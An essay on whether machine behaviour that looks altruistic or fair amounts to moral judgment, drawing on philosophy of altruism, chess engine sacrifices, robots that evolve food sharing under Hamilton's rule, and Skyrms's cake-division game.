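# Altruism-like and fairness-like behaviour in machines, and whether it amounts to moral judgment

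## What separates helpful behaviour from moral judgment

Some artificial systems behave in ways that would pass for generosity or fairness in a human. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists who write about such behaviour often use "altruism", "fairness" and "moral" to mean different things, which explains part of the disagreement over whether machines can be moral.

Three examples show the range of machine behaviour that can look altruistic or fair. A chess program lets its opponent capture its queen, the strongest piece on the board, and wins the game a few moves later. A small robot, whose control program evolved over many generations of simulated selection, shares the food it finds with other robots, which lowers its own score and raises theirs. A bank uses a classifier, a program that sorts loan applicants into those likely and unlikely to repay. The bank's engineers have adjusted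 it so that it wrongly turns away creditworthy people at the same rate in two ethnic groups.

Observers readily use moral words for machines, saying that a chess program sacrifices its queen, a robot shares a meal, or a lending classifier is fair. Few would praise the chess program for selflessness, because only its own side gains from the loss of the queen. The robot's sharing, however, does benefit other robots and leaves it with less. The classifier's decisions affect real people who have a great deal at stake, but the program itself loses nothing, and the concern for equal treatment came from its engineers. If these machines lack something that moral judgment requires, it may therefore differ from case to case. Some philosophers hold that a machine with the right inner organisation would lack nothing.

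### Helping, caring and judging

Behavioural altruism is action that benefits another and harms oneself, whatever causes it. Biologists measure the benefit and harm in expected offspring and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, require no intention to help. A worker honey bee, for example, dies defending the hive when she stings a mammal, because her barbed sting tears out. The encyclopedia's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* explains this by kin selection. Workers in a hive are sterile and typically sisters, and bee genetics makes them more closely related to one another than they would be to their own young. A gene that leads workers to die for the hive can therefore spread through the relatives they save. This explanation does not depend on what the bee wants, or on whether she wants anything.

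Defining altruism by its effects on reproductive fitness has some odd results. *Philosophical Egoism* gives the example of smoking, which it takes from the economist Ernst Fehr. The smoker smokes for his own pleasure, but his smoking counts as biologically altruistic because it lowers his reproductive fitness and leaves everybody else with one less competitor for resources.

Psychological altruism is acting from a desire for another's good for their own sake. To adapt an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism, a man who gives a friend a book because he thinks she will enjoy it is a psychological altruist, even if the book has no effect on how many children she has. How such desires arose is a separate question from whether people have them. Someone who sends UNICEF a cheque for children in Darfur helps strangers who cannot repay her. On one hypothesis, she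 does so because people evolved a general kindness when nearly everyone they met was a relative or a likely cooperative partner, and that kindness now extends to strangers. Even if that is true, the donor still wants the children to eat, for their sake. A motive's origin in natural selection or a training run does not by itself show that the motive is not care.

Behaviour also does not show which motive caused it. In *Psychological Egoism*, May (2011) imagines Pam, who saves Jim from a burning office building. Most people would say that she wanted Jim to live. A psychological egoist, who thinks that all motives are ultimately self-interested, would say that she wanted some benefit to herself, whether she knows it or not, and the rescue looks the same either way.

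In *Altruism as a Thick Concept*, Schefczyk and Peacock (2010) object that the behavioural and psychological definitions of altruism are purely descriptive, while the everyday word also has a normative component. This makes the word risky to use of machines, because a system may meet the behavioural definition and then receive the praise that goes with the everyday meaning.

A moral judgment is a judgment that something is right, wrong, good or owed, as distinct from a judgment that it serves a given goal. Caring about someone is not a moral judgment. The encyclopedia's entry on altruism describes a mother who thinks her adult son would benefit from her advice but keeps quiet because she believes it is not her place to interfere. Her belief about what she owes him stops her from doing him good. Fairness often stops people from helping in the same way, as when an examiner fails a friend's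 weak paper. So a system could in principle care about someone without making moral judgments, and it could judge fairly without caring much.

A person has moral motivation when a moral judgment, or the considerations that make an act right, move her to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of someone who judges that she should keep a promise rather than help a stranger in need. She will ordinarily feel some pull towards keeping the promise, and if she changes her mind about which matters more, the pull will ordinarily shift to helping the stranger. An observer can look for this shift, because a motive that stays the same when the judgment changes probably did not come from the judgment.

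A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against an act, such as the pain it would cause. An adult who spends borrowed money instead of repaying it is a moral agent, so her creditor can ask her why she did it, resent it and expect an apology. A toddler who takes the same money is not yet a moral agent. Moral agents often behave badly, and sometimes their conduct gives no sign of their morality. *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* (Volkov, 2026) describes citizens whom a dictatorship forces to inform on their neighbours, even though they feel intense guilt and want to stop.

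### Kant's shopkeeper and Joyce's distinction

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) contains a well-known example of a right act with a self-interested motive. A shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can buy from him safely, because honest dealing is good for trade. Kant says the shopkeeper acts in conformity with duty but not from duty. The difference would matter if he were leaving town tomorrow and serving a customer who could not count. He would still have a moral reason to charge the fair price, but no longer a commercial one.

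The shopkeeper is still a moral agent. He could consider whether overcharging is wrong, and perhaps sometimes does, but he doesn't set his prices on that basis. The bee can't consider such a question. A machine that treats people well might be able to make moral judgments but not act on them, like the shopkeeper, or be unable to make them at all, like the bee, and a critic of machine morality needs to say which. (Whether a right act deserves credit when done from the wrong motive is a separate question, about what philosophers call moral worth.) In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks makes a related point with chess, where the same move can be a blunder, a way to keep the game interesting, a kindness to a child or an attempt to hustle an opponent.

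In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce distinguishes between helping, sacrificing one's fitness, and altruism, which he defines as acting out of concern for another. A creature could do all three and still have no morality. Singer (2006), reviewing the book, describes what Joyce thinks morality adds. Morality concerns how people treat one another and is linked to emotions such as guilt. A moral judgment expresses an attitude but also asserts something. It also has what Joyce calls "practical clout", a combination of authority and inescapability. For example, the demand to keep one's word applies even to someone who says she has no interest in doing so. Joyce does not require every one of these elements in every case, because he thinks the ordinary concept of morality is somewhat indeterminate.

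An animal with a strong aversion to biting its siblings will leave them alone, perhaps more reliably than a human child would. But it can have this aversion without thinking that biting is forbidden, let alone that a biter deserves punishment. If aversion is enough to prevent biting, it is unclear why moral judgment would also have evolved. Joyce suggests that judgment motivates people when prudence falters. A woman who feels guilty when she lets down a friend may be a more reliable partner than one who only calculates, and others will learn that they can rely on her. The philosopher Philip Kitcher similarly proposes that our early ancestors' altruism was fragile and that selfish drives kept overriding it. A capacity to make and follow judgments about how one ought to behave then steadied that altruism, which made larger groups possible. These accounts are speculative, but if they are roughly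 right, caring and judging function differently, and one could look for the difference in how a system works.

People disagree about where to draw the line even for animals. The primatologist Frans de Waal reported that a chimpanzee called Puist helped another, Luit, to fend off an attack by a third, Nikkie. When Nikkie later attacked Puist, Luit ignored her appeals for help, and after the fight Puist furiously attacked Luit. De Waal thought that if Luit's failure to help had enraged her, this would suggest a sense of justice like the human one. Joyce disagrees. He ties moral judgment to moral language, and holds that to be competent in that language, one must know that using it seriously means subscribing to a practical standard. Singer replies that one can always make the requirements stricter until nothing a chimpanzee does will count. There is a similar dispute about fairness. Brown capuchin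 monkeys protest when a companion gets a better reward for a similar task, and researchers still argue over whether a dislike of unequal treatment explains it.

Singer has a point about the bar, but Joyce's condition also guards against the opposite mistake, since a speaker or a program might produce all the right moral sentences without subscribing to anything.

### Two meanings of "functional similarity"

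People who call a machine functionally similar to a moral agent can mean that it is behaviourally similar or that it is functionally equivalent. A behaviourally similar machine produces the same outputs as a moral agent over some range of situations. A functionally equivalent machine has inner states that play the same causal roles as a moral agent's beliefs, desires and judgments. Functional equivalence is the relevant notion for functionalism, the view in the philosophy of mind that what makes a state a belief or a desire is what typically causes it and what it causes in turn, not what it is made of.

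Kant's shopkeeper charges a fair price because he believes it is good for business. A rival next door might charge the same price because she thinks cheating is wrong. The two would be behaviourally similar over years of ordinary trading, but not functionally equivalent, because his prices depend on a belief about profit and hers on a judgment about honesty. They would act differently only in situations that never arise in ordinary trading.

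The same gap appears in a debate about evolutionary game theory, which models populations of players who switch to whatever strategies do best. In many such models the population settles on sharing evenly, and some modellers have offered this as an explanation of justice. The philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander, who built models of this kind, came to think that they could show only why people would act as if they were punishing cheats, not why they really punish. Volkov illustrates this worry with a "zombie world". Each morning its inhabitants recite their strategy for the day, which is to punish anyone who shares unevenly, even when this leaves them worse off, and to stop sharing if the neighbours who have stopped are doing better. They remind themselves that this strategy serves their own success, and then behave just as moral people do. Volkov concludes that they follow rules out of expedience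 and that their world contains no morality.

This argument works against behavioural similarity but not against functional equivalence, because the story removes the motives behind the behaviour, and those are the inner states whose roles matter to a functionalist. Philosophers of mind, however, usually use "zombie" to mean a creature that matches a human being in all its physical workings and lacks only phenomenal consciousness, the subjective experience of being in a state. That kind of zombie does bear on functional equivalence, and anyone who thinks moral judgment requires experience will want to invoke it.

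Volkov replies to Alexander with a counterexample to the claim that no computational model could capture morality. Psychologists often define an emotion by what sets it off and what it inclines a person to do. On one such account, guilt is set off by a person's own wrongdoing and inclines them to send a signal that disadvantages them and wins the empathy of others. Anger is set off by a threat or unfair treatment and inclines a person to correct the offender. A programmer can write roles like these into simulated agents. Volkov borrows a theory of morality called emotionism, on which moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions. If emotionism is true, a population that evolved these roles would have evolved a morality and not just its outward show. Volkov does not claim that it is true, since the counterexample needs only a theory that is not implausible. The argument leaves out feelings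 altogether, on the ground that no computational model can track the emergence of experience.

Showing that one machine merely behaves like a moral agent does not show that a machine whose internal states play the right roles would also lack moral judgment. Likewise, even if functional equivalence to people were enough for moral judgment, a system that matches people only in its outputs would not qualify on that basis. Behaviour is still evidence about inner organisation, and it is stronger evidence when the match with people covers a wide range of situations, including unusual ones. A match over a narrow range is weaker evidence because a system organised very differently could easily produce it.

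### The four questions

These distinctions yield four questions to put to any machine that appears generous or fair.

1. Does the system give up anything by its own standard of success?
2. Is there another party whose interests or claims are at stake?
3. Is that party's good or claim the reason the system acts?
4. Does the system judge the act right, or could it ask whether it is?

Whether an act counts as a sacrifice depends on the standard used to measure loss. A worker bee that dies defending her colony loses her life, but a biologist who counts copies of her genes instead of her survival may find a net gain. For an artificial system, the natural standard is its objective function, the quantity it was built or trained to maximize or minimize. An observer who picks another standard can find sacrifices almost anywhere.

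Identifying what caused a system to help is not enough to establish its reason for helping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evolution and morality mentions post-hypnotic suggestion. Someone whose belief was planted by a hypnotist may later offer reasons for it, but these are rationalisations because they did not produce the belief. To conclude that a system helped for the other party's sake, one needs grounds for thinking that the other party's good led it to help, and the system's own statement that it did is at most part of those grounds.

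Sparks uses "moral judgment" to mean a judgment whose content is moral, whereas writers on machine ethics often use the term for any decision with moral significance, such as a risk score or a diagnosis. A being passes Sparks's test for moral judgment if, however it describes what it is about to do, it can still ask "yes, but would it be right?" and the answer affects what it does. Someone who mechanically read every moral question as a question about maximising utility would fail, even if utilitarianism were correct and all their actions were right. An agent with a fixed objective would also fail, because it cannot question its own goal. The test does not require correct answers, and Sparks sees no reason to think that a machine could never pass it.

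One may doubt the test because it rests on the assumption that "right" always means something more than any ordinary property, such as keeping a promise or relieving pain. Some philosophers deny this. If they are correct, a system that tracked the relevant property and guided its actions by it might be judging acts right without also asking whether acts with that property are right. These philosophers would still need to explain how such a system differs from an accurate detector of the property.

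The human and animal cases show how the answers can come apart.

| Case | Cost? | Another party? | That party's good or claim as the reason? | Judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker bee stings a mammal | Yes, her life; arguably not, if one counts copies of her genes | Yes, the hive | No | No |
| Kant's shopkeeper charges a child the fair price | No, honesty pays | Yes, the customer | No, profit is the reason | He is capable of it, but it does not move him |
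| A man gives a friend a book | Yes, a small one | Yes, the friend | Yes | Not necessarily; he may only want to please her |
| A mother withholds advice | Yes, she forgoes a chance to help her son | Yes, the son | Yes, his claim to run his own life | Yes |

### Belief, desire and the pull of a moral judgment

Whether a machine's behaviour amounts to moral judgment depends partly on what moral judgments are and what, if anything, makes them true, which are questions in metaethics. Beliefs are meant to fit the world and desires to change it, and moral judgments seem to do both. Cognitivists take moral judgments to be beliefs, which can be true or false, while noncognitivists take them to express desires or similar states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral motivation, the dominant view is still the Humean theory, on which a belief motivates only in combination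 with a desire. Opponents reply that a moral belief can motivate by itself, and Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, describes another proposal, that moral judgments are a third kind of state with features of both beliefs and desires. Internalists hold that, necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Bromwich (2013) points out that this thesis is compatible with both cognitivism and noncognitivism. Externalists hold that the link between judgment and motivation is contingent, and cite everyday amoralists, who seem to make moral judgments without being motivated by them.

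Suppose a program labels acts as wrong very accurately, but the labels have no effect on what it does. An internalist has to deny that the program makes moral judgments. An externalist who thinks moral judgments are beliefs can accept that it does, provided it has beliefs at all. A noncognitivist will ask whether anything that drives the program's choices resembles disapproval.

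## Chess programs that sacrifice pieces

A chess program gives up a piece when it rates the resulting positions above any it could reach by keeping the piece. Players call such a move a sacrifice whether a person or a computer makes it. The calculation is simple enough to follow by hand, so one can check whether anything in it resembles generosity.

### How a program comes to give up its queen

The program lists every legal move, then every legal reply to each move, and so on, building a tree of possible continuations. The tree grows too fast for any computer to follow it to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and scores the positions it has reached with an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. It then passes these numbers back up the tree using a rule called minimax. A position takes the value of the best available move if it is the program's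 turn, or of the reply that is worst for the program if it is the opponent's turn.

Suppose the program plays White and its numbers are expected scores, with 1 for a certain win, 0 for a certain loss and 0.5 for a draw. It has a quiet move worth 0.55. It can also offer its queen, after which Black has two replies, leading to positions worth 0.71 and 0.64 to White. The rule assumes that Black will choose the reply that leaves White with 0.64, so the offer is worth 0.64:

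max(0.55, min(0.71, 0.64)) = 0.64

Suppose a chess program playing White can make a quiet move worth 0.55 or sacrifice its queen, after which Black has two replies, worth 0.71 and 0.64 to White. Minimax assumes Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so it values the sacrifice at 0.64 and the program gives up its queen. If a deeper search finds a better defence for Black that lowers the 0.64 to 0.50, the program plays the quiet move instead. It does this even though the two replies still average 0.605, because minimax doesn't count on Black making a mistake. If the program examines the 0.50 reply first, it can skip the other, since one reply worth less than 0.55 is enough to reject the sacrifice. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, lets programs search much deeper in the same time.

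Traditional evaluation functions give the queen a value, usually about nine times that of a pawn, which estimates how much a queen helps its owner to win. The calculation has no term for the queen's own good, so it includes no loss to the queen when the program sacrifices it for a larger advantage.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed this plan. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that it examined an average of 126 million positions a second during its longer searches. Its evaluation function was essentially a sum of values for about 8,000 features, from a particular piece on a particular square to the safety of the king, and the team set most of the values by hand. A sacrifice could score well because the enemy king's exposure was worth more than the lost material, or because the search ran far enough ahead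 to reach checkmate or a larger gain of material. To catch such gains, the designers made the program look further along forcing lines than along quiet ones. In three minutes it covered every line to a depth of about twelve moves, counting each side's moves separately, and the team estimated that it could follow some lines as far as forty.

### Learned estimates of winning chances

Kasparov tried to exploit a weakness in hand-set values. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) recount in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that he won the first game of the 1997 match, in which he gave up a rook for a lesser piece and a pawn. He believed computers misjudged unequal exchanges of material.

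AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind announced in 2017, has no hand-set piece values. Its developers gave it the rules of chess and had it play millions of games against itself. A neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move, which indicates how promising the move looks, and an estimate of the final result. The search consists of many short explorations of the tree. At each position on the way down, the program follows the move with the highest value of

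Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of earlier explorations of that move, seen from the side whose turn it is, and P is the network's probability for the move. The program has explored the move n times and the position N times, and c is a constant. The formula favours moves that have done well so far and moves that look promising but have hardly been tried. When an exploration reaches a new position, the network estimates the result, and the program adds the estimate to the average for every move that led there. After the search, the program plays the move it has explored most. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual results of games and its probabilities closer to the choices the search made.

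This kind of search averages the values of the opponent's replies, whereas minimax takes the worst case, but the two usually reach the same result. In the version of the example where Black's replies are worth 0.71 and 0.50 to White, the sacrifice averages 0.605 if early explorations divide evenly between the replies, which makes it look better than the quiet move. As the search finds that the 0.50 reply is better for Black, it explores that reply more often. Once nine in ten explorations go there, the average falls to 0.521, below the value of the quiet move.

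Today's strongest engines all use learned evaluation. Stockfish, long one of the strongest, still searches with alpha-beta pruning, but since 2020 it has evaluated positions with a small, fast neural network, and by early 2024 its developers had removed the hand-written evaluation. Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero's design. In these systems a queen has no fixed value. It matters only as far as positions with a queen tend to lead to wins, so the engine can sacrifice it for an advantage that no programmer described. Neither the learned evaluation nor the hand-written one includes the queen's own good.

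### Deep Blue's knight

The most famous sacrifice by a computer came in the sixth and last game of Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov, with the score level. On his seventh move Kasparov, playing Black, attacked a white knight with a pawn. Deep Blue used the knight to capture a defended pawn on e6. It got only that pawn for the knight, but Kasparov's king could no longer castle to safety and his queen blocked one of his bishops. He resigned after Deep Blue's nineteenth move.

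Deep Blue probably did not calculate this sacrifice. In *1997 Rematch*, Seirawan, a grandmaster who commented on the match for the audience, describes the move as part of a well-known trap. He says that White had won every game in his database in which Black answered as Kasparov did, and remarks in passing that Deep Blue "was told to sacrifice a Knight". The machine had several stores of ready-made moves. According to Campbell and colleagues, grandmasters had built an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand, and the team could make last-minute changes in a small "override" book. The program also drew on a database of 700,000 grandmaster games and gave bonuses to moves that strong players had favoured. If one move's bonus was far larger than the others', the program could play it without any search.

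*Kasparov slams Illescas 'confession'* (The Chess Connoisseur, 2009) summarises an interview in which Miguel Illescas, one of the grandmasters who worked on Deep Blue's opening book, recalled that the team had studied this variation on the morning of the game. A poster in the online forum thread *Will computers ever solve chess?* quotes him at more length, saying that they told the machine to take on e6 if Kasparov pushed the pawn: "Just play, don't think". *Kasparov's ruin*, a user's blog post on Lichess, says the move was added to the book the day before the game, and argues that the sacrifice paid off too slowly for Deep Blue to have calculated it to a clear conclusion.

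These accounts are late and mostly second-hand. They also fit poorly with a statement by Campbell and colleagues that none of the preparation aimed specifically at Kasparov came up in the match, unless the team did not count a last-minute entry as such preparation. Even if Illescas misremembered, the grandmaster database could have favoured the move. Kasparov may have expected Deep Blue to calculate its reply rather than look it up. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he knew that his pawn move could provoke the sacrifice but assumed that the line was not in Deep Blue's book. Schaeffer and Plaat thought it more likely that he had played two moves in the wrong order.

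Kasparov's eleventh move was new, and from then on Deep Blue had to calculate its moves instead of taking them from its opening book. It offered a bishop on move 17 and gave up a rook on move 18 to win Kasparov's queen. Seirawan treats this as the kind of tactics that computers calculate best. Modern engines also find the earlier knight sacrifice without a book. A program that looks up the sacrifice and one that searches for it behave similarly in that position, but their inner workings have little in common.

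### Giving up a piece and giving up the game

Neither a stored sacrifice nor a calculated one leaves the program worse off by its own standard. In the worked example, White's expected score rises from 0.55 to 0.64. Nobody else's good could be the reason for the move, because the sacrifice works against the opponent and nothing can go well or badly for the queen. The program also doesn't judge the move to be morally right. Sparks points out that when a player is trying to win, a good chess move is simply one that makes winning more likely. A program that ranks moves by expected score ranks them as good only in that sense, and it cannot assess whether it ought to win.

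Most sacrifices by human chess players are not moral acts either. A grandmaster who gives up her queen to force checkmate is not being selfless, and she chooses the move partly as a program does. Ford and Hayes (1997), in *What's Wrong With HAL?*, note that human players also look ahead and evaluate future positions, and they call the differences between Deep Blue and Kasparov "more quantitative than qualitative". The fact that a program's sacrifice is not a moral act is therefore weak evidence about what machines in general can or cannot do.

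The grandmaster can also lose on purpose. Dennett (1996), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, imagines one who subtly throws a game to save a life, to avoid humiliating a loved one or to keep a promise. She gives up a win for someone else's sake. She might spare a loved one humiliation out of affection alone, without thinking about right and wrong, but keeping a promise ordinarily involves a judgment about what she owes. Dennett adds that people might blame a player who failed to throw the game in such circumstances, and that throwing a match could also be a terrible crime.

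A minimax program cannot deliberately lose a game, because it never chooses a move that it rates lower than another. Dennett calls Deep Blue an intentional system, meaning that one can predict and explain its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He also credits it with beating Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. He argues that its chief designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, did not find the winning moves, just as Kasparov's teachers do not win Kasparov's games. Ford and Hayes instead regard Deep Blue as a tool with no agenda of its own, and suggest that Kasparov was really playing a human who used it to choose moves. Dennett's argument is persuasive for moves that the machine found by searching, but much less so for the 1997 knight sacrifice if the team had told the machine that morning what to play.

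Dennett finds it hard to say what Deep Blue lacks if we consider only chess, where it has no opportunity to cheat or do anything else blameworthy. For the same reason, we should not read too much into its clean record or its lack of generosity. But he thinks a system needs more than a wider range of situations to be morally responsible. It must also have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, and Deep Blue showed little sign of either. As far as he knew, it could not examine or criticise the parameters that governed its search. AlphaZero's parameters did change during training, but an outside algorithm changed them, always to improve its play.

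An engineer can make a program play badly on purpose. Kofman, Campitelli and Levin needed a weak opponent for an experiment in *Chess as a Model of Collective Intelligence*, published in 2025. They had Stockfish play its third-best move in some games and choose at random between its second- and third-best moves in others. A spectator might have taken it for a patient adult playing with a child. One could even say that it gave something up, since its evaluation ranked other moves higher. But the rule for choosing moves is also part of the program, and if its standard includes that rule, it did exactly what the standard required.

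Sparks's example of the blunder, the kindness to a child and the hustle shows that the moves alone cannot settle this. Work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, usually treats a chess move as the same action whatever the reason for it. People also distinguish actions by the player's knowledge, motives and intentions, which affect what she would do in other circumstances. Someone who leaves her queen undefended out of kindness will probably stop if the child begins to feel patronised. A hustler will stop once there is no money to win, and a player who has blundered would take the move back if she could. The weakened Stockfish would go on choosing its third-best move against any opponent, because the researchers' setting does not depend on the opponent's feelings or money.

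### Chess in which the pieces decide

The verdict on chess sacrifices depends on the pieces being mere equipment, but Kofman and colleagues tested a form of chess with no central player, in which each piece chose among its own moves. A piece could see only a limited distance, had no memory of earlier moves and evaluated only its next move. It counted the turns since its last capture, which the researchers call hunger, and the turns since it last moved. Pieces also shared with their teammates where they had seen the enemy king and the most valuable enemy piece. Each piece scored its possible moves by adding up weighted considerations, and the piece with the highest-scoring move played it.

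Each piece decided separately, but all followed the same policy, a set of 13 numbers. An evolutionary algorithm refined a population of 200 such policies over 500 generations, favouring those whose teams won most often. Against the weakened Stockfish, pieces that moved at random won no games, pieces with hand-written rules won about 20 per cent, and the evolved teams reached 44 per cent. The researchers estimated the evolved teams' best play at a rating of about 1050, roughly that of a human novice.

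The winning policies contained these weights, among others:

| What the weight rewards | Possible range | Best policy in each of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Moving when already under attack | −100 to 100 | 12, 12, 20, 22 |
| Moving to a square where an enemy could capture the piece | −100 to 100 | 1, 2, 2, 3 |
| Moving to a square that a teammate defends | −100 to 100 | 5, 23, 24, 34 |
| Moving closer to one's own king when an enemy is near it | −100 to 100 | −38, −29, −9, −8 |
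| Moving when hungry | 0 to 5 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 |

Kofman and colleagues describe the pieces as cautious when under attack and courageous when choosing where to go. But the weights on entering danger are so close to zero that "indifferent" would fit just as well. Some apparent sacrifices were mistakes. In a variant with an added drive to threaten enemy pieces, the queen sometimes captured a pawn and the opponent then took the queen. Stockfish might make the same capture after finding a win several moves later, but these pieces could not look that far ahead.

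Whether a sacrificed piece loses anything depends on how loss is measured. The researchers gave each piece drives to capture and to avoid capture, so a piece that moves into danger and is captured has lost something by that standard. But the piece actually maximises its move score, and the winning policies add a point or more to that score for the danger, so by this measure it has lost nothing. The worker bee raised the same difficulty, but the comparison is imperfect. A captured piece has no offspring to lose, since the algorithm copies only the shared policy, based on the team's results. Biologists who measure loss in offspring would find no individual sacrifice here.

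There are also other parties now, though only in a thin sense. The researchers say that the pieces have goals in the way a self-regulating device does, without knowing it. If having such goals is enough for having interests, one piece's capture can serve the interests of others. Many philosophers would say that it isn't enough, and that a piece can no more benefit than a thermostat can.

Only one of the policy's rules responded to a teammate in trouble, the rule for approaching a threatened king, and selection pushed its weight below zero in all four runs. The researchers think that defending the king made the team too passive. Teammates also affect the score for moving to a defended square, but only as protection for the piece that moves. A piece could therefore risk itself and help its side win without its policy taking the others' good into account. If the weight for a threatened king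 had been positive, the pieces would at least have responded to another's danger, and it would have been harder to say whether that response was a rudimentary form of concern, though they still could not have considered whether they owed the king help.

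## Robots and simulated populations that evolve sharing

All the chess pieces in an evolved team followed one policy, so no piece competed with its teammates. Helping is harder to explain among individuals that do compete, because a helper leaves fewer descendants than a neighbour who accepts help and gives none. Selection should therefore remove the tendency to help, but kin selection can preserve it, as it does in worker bees. Researchers have tested that explanation on simulated robots. Philosophers have used similar models to explain why people divide things equally, and there is a dispute over whether those models explain fairness or only fair-looking behaviour.

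### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton stated the condition under which kin selection favours help. Suppose a gene makes its carrier help another animal, at a cost to the carrier of c offspring and a benefit to the other of b offspring. According to Hamilton's rule, the gene spreads when

r × b > c

Here r is relatedness, which measures how much more genetically alike two animals are than two members of the population picked at random. It is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for cousins. Help that leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more will therefore spread among siblings (0.5 × 3 = 1.5) but not among cousins (0.125 × 3 = 0.375).

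### The foraging robots

Biologists can rarely measure b and c in living animals, so most tests of the rule have not been numerical. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided the problem by simulating robots whose costs and benefits they could set. Eight small wheeled robots searched an arena half a metre square for eight food items and pushed them to a white wall. Six sensors, which could detect food, other robots and the colour of the walls, fed a neural network with 33 connections. Two of the network's outputs set the speeds of the wheels. The third determined who got the credit for any item the robot delivered. Either the robot kept the credit, worth c points, or the other seven robots divided b points equally among themselves. A robot's score was therefore

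c × (items it delivered and kept) + (b ÷ 7) × (items the others delivered and shared)

Each robot had an artificial genome of 33 numbers, which set the strengths of the 33 connections. The numbers were random at first. After each generation, an algorithm chose genomes to copy with probability proportional to their robots' scores, occasionally recombined pairs of them, and added random mutations. Nobody programmed the robots to share, and no robot learned during its lifetime.

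The researchers controlled relatedness by putting clones in the same group. Eight identical genomes gave a relatedness of 1, and seven copies of one genome with one copy of another gave about 0.75. Groups with three genomes in the proportions 6:1:1 and 3:3:2 gave about 0.5 and 0.25, and groups picked at random gave 0. They combined these five levels with five ratios of c to b, and ran each of the 25 combinations in 20 separate populations of 200 groups for 500 generations.

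If every robot in a group of eight clones delivers one item and shares it, each receives b ÷ 7 points from each of the other seven, or b in total. If they all keep their items, each receives c. Clones that share therefore outscore clones that keep whenever b is larger than c. In a group picked at random, what a robot receives from the others does not depend on its own genome, so it always scores c more per item by keeping its food than by sharing it.

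At the start, robots shared about half of the food they delivered. Over the generations they became much better foragers. Sharing became common in every treatment where relatedness was above c/b, the threshold given by Hamilton's rule, and rare in every treatment where it was below. When c was a hundredth of b, for example, robots shared nearly all their food in every treatment with related robots and almost none when they were unrelated. At the threshold, where neither sharing food nor keeping it had an advantage, sharing stayed near its starting level on average but varied widely between populations, as expected if it changed only by chance. Mutation kept sharing from disappearing or becoming universal.

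This was a demanding test of Hamilton's rule in one respect, because his derivation assumes that genes have small effects that simply add up, and the robots' genes did not. In the two treatments the researchers examined closely, more than 40 per cent of single mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter, and in nearly 60 per cent of cases a mutation's effect depended on another gene. The rule still predicted when sharing would evolve. The test was easy in another respect, because a shared item earned the same points whether or not the recipients shared too, whereas in nature the value of help often depends on what others do.

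The robots evolved only in simulation, because evolving real robots over hundreds of generations would have been impractical. The simulator modelled the physics of a real robot called Alice. Waibel and colleagues report that in earlier work they had transferred evolved genomes to physical robots, which behaved much as they had in simulation. This is evidence that the simulated movements were realistic, but it is little evidence about the sharing, because a robot pushed food to the wall in the same way whether or not it shared. The third output changed only how points were allocated, so someone watching the arena could not have told which robots were sharing.

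### Dividing a cake

The philosopher Brian Skyrms used a similar kind of model to study fairness. In Divide-the-Cake, two players each demand part of a cake without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. In a common version the cake has ten slices and players demand three, five or seven. The payoffs to a player are:

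| | Partner demands 3 | Partner demands 5 | Partner demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player demands 3 (modest) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Player demands 5 (fair) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Player demands 7 (greedy) | 7 | 0 | 0 |

In experiments, most people demand half, and they typically say they do so because an equal split is fair. Rational self-interest alone does not explain this, because an unequal split can be just as stable. If one player is going to demand seven out of ten, the other can do no better than demand three.

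Skyrms proposed that the equal split might have evolved. He imagined a large population whose members each have a fixed demand and play against partners picked at random. The population changes by a rule called replicator dynamics, which in its simplest form is

new share = old share × (strategy's average payoff ÷ population's average payoff)

A strategy becomes more common when its payoff is above average and rarer when its payoff is below. The rule comes from biology, where payoffs represent offspring. Skyrms (1999), in *Reply to critics*, defends it as a model of culture as well, arguing that people imitate those who do well.

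Suppose 20 per cent of a population are modest, 50 per cent are fair and 30 per cent are greedy. Modest players always get 3. Fair players get 5 unless their partner is greedy, in which case they get nothing, so they average 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. Greedy players get 7 from modest partners and nothing from anyone else, so they average 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. The population average is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.3 × 1.4 = 2.77.

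| Demand | Share now | Average payoff | Share after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 3.0 | 22% |
| 5 | 50% | 3.5 | 63% |
| 7 | 30% | 1.4 | 15% |

The share of fair players grows fastest. The share of modest players also grows a little at first, but with fewer greedy players, the population's average payoff rises to 3.56 in the next step, above the modest players' payoff of 3. Their share then shrinks too, and the population moves towards one in which everyone demands half.

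The same rule can also keep a population unfair. Suppose 3/7 of the players are modest, 4/7 are greedy and nobody is fair. The modest get 3 and the greedy average 7 × 3/7, which is also 3, so neither group grows. If the greedy became slightly more common, they would clash more often and earn less, which would bring their numbers back down. A fair newcomer would earn only 5 × 3/7, or about 2.1, so fair demands would die out. The population is also wasteful, because about a third of its meetings are between two greedy players, who both get nothing. Its members average 3 slices when they could have had 5.

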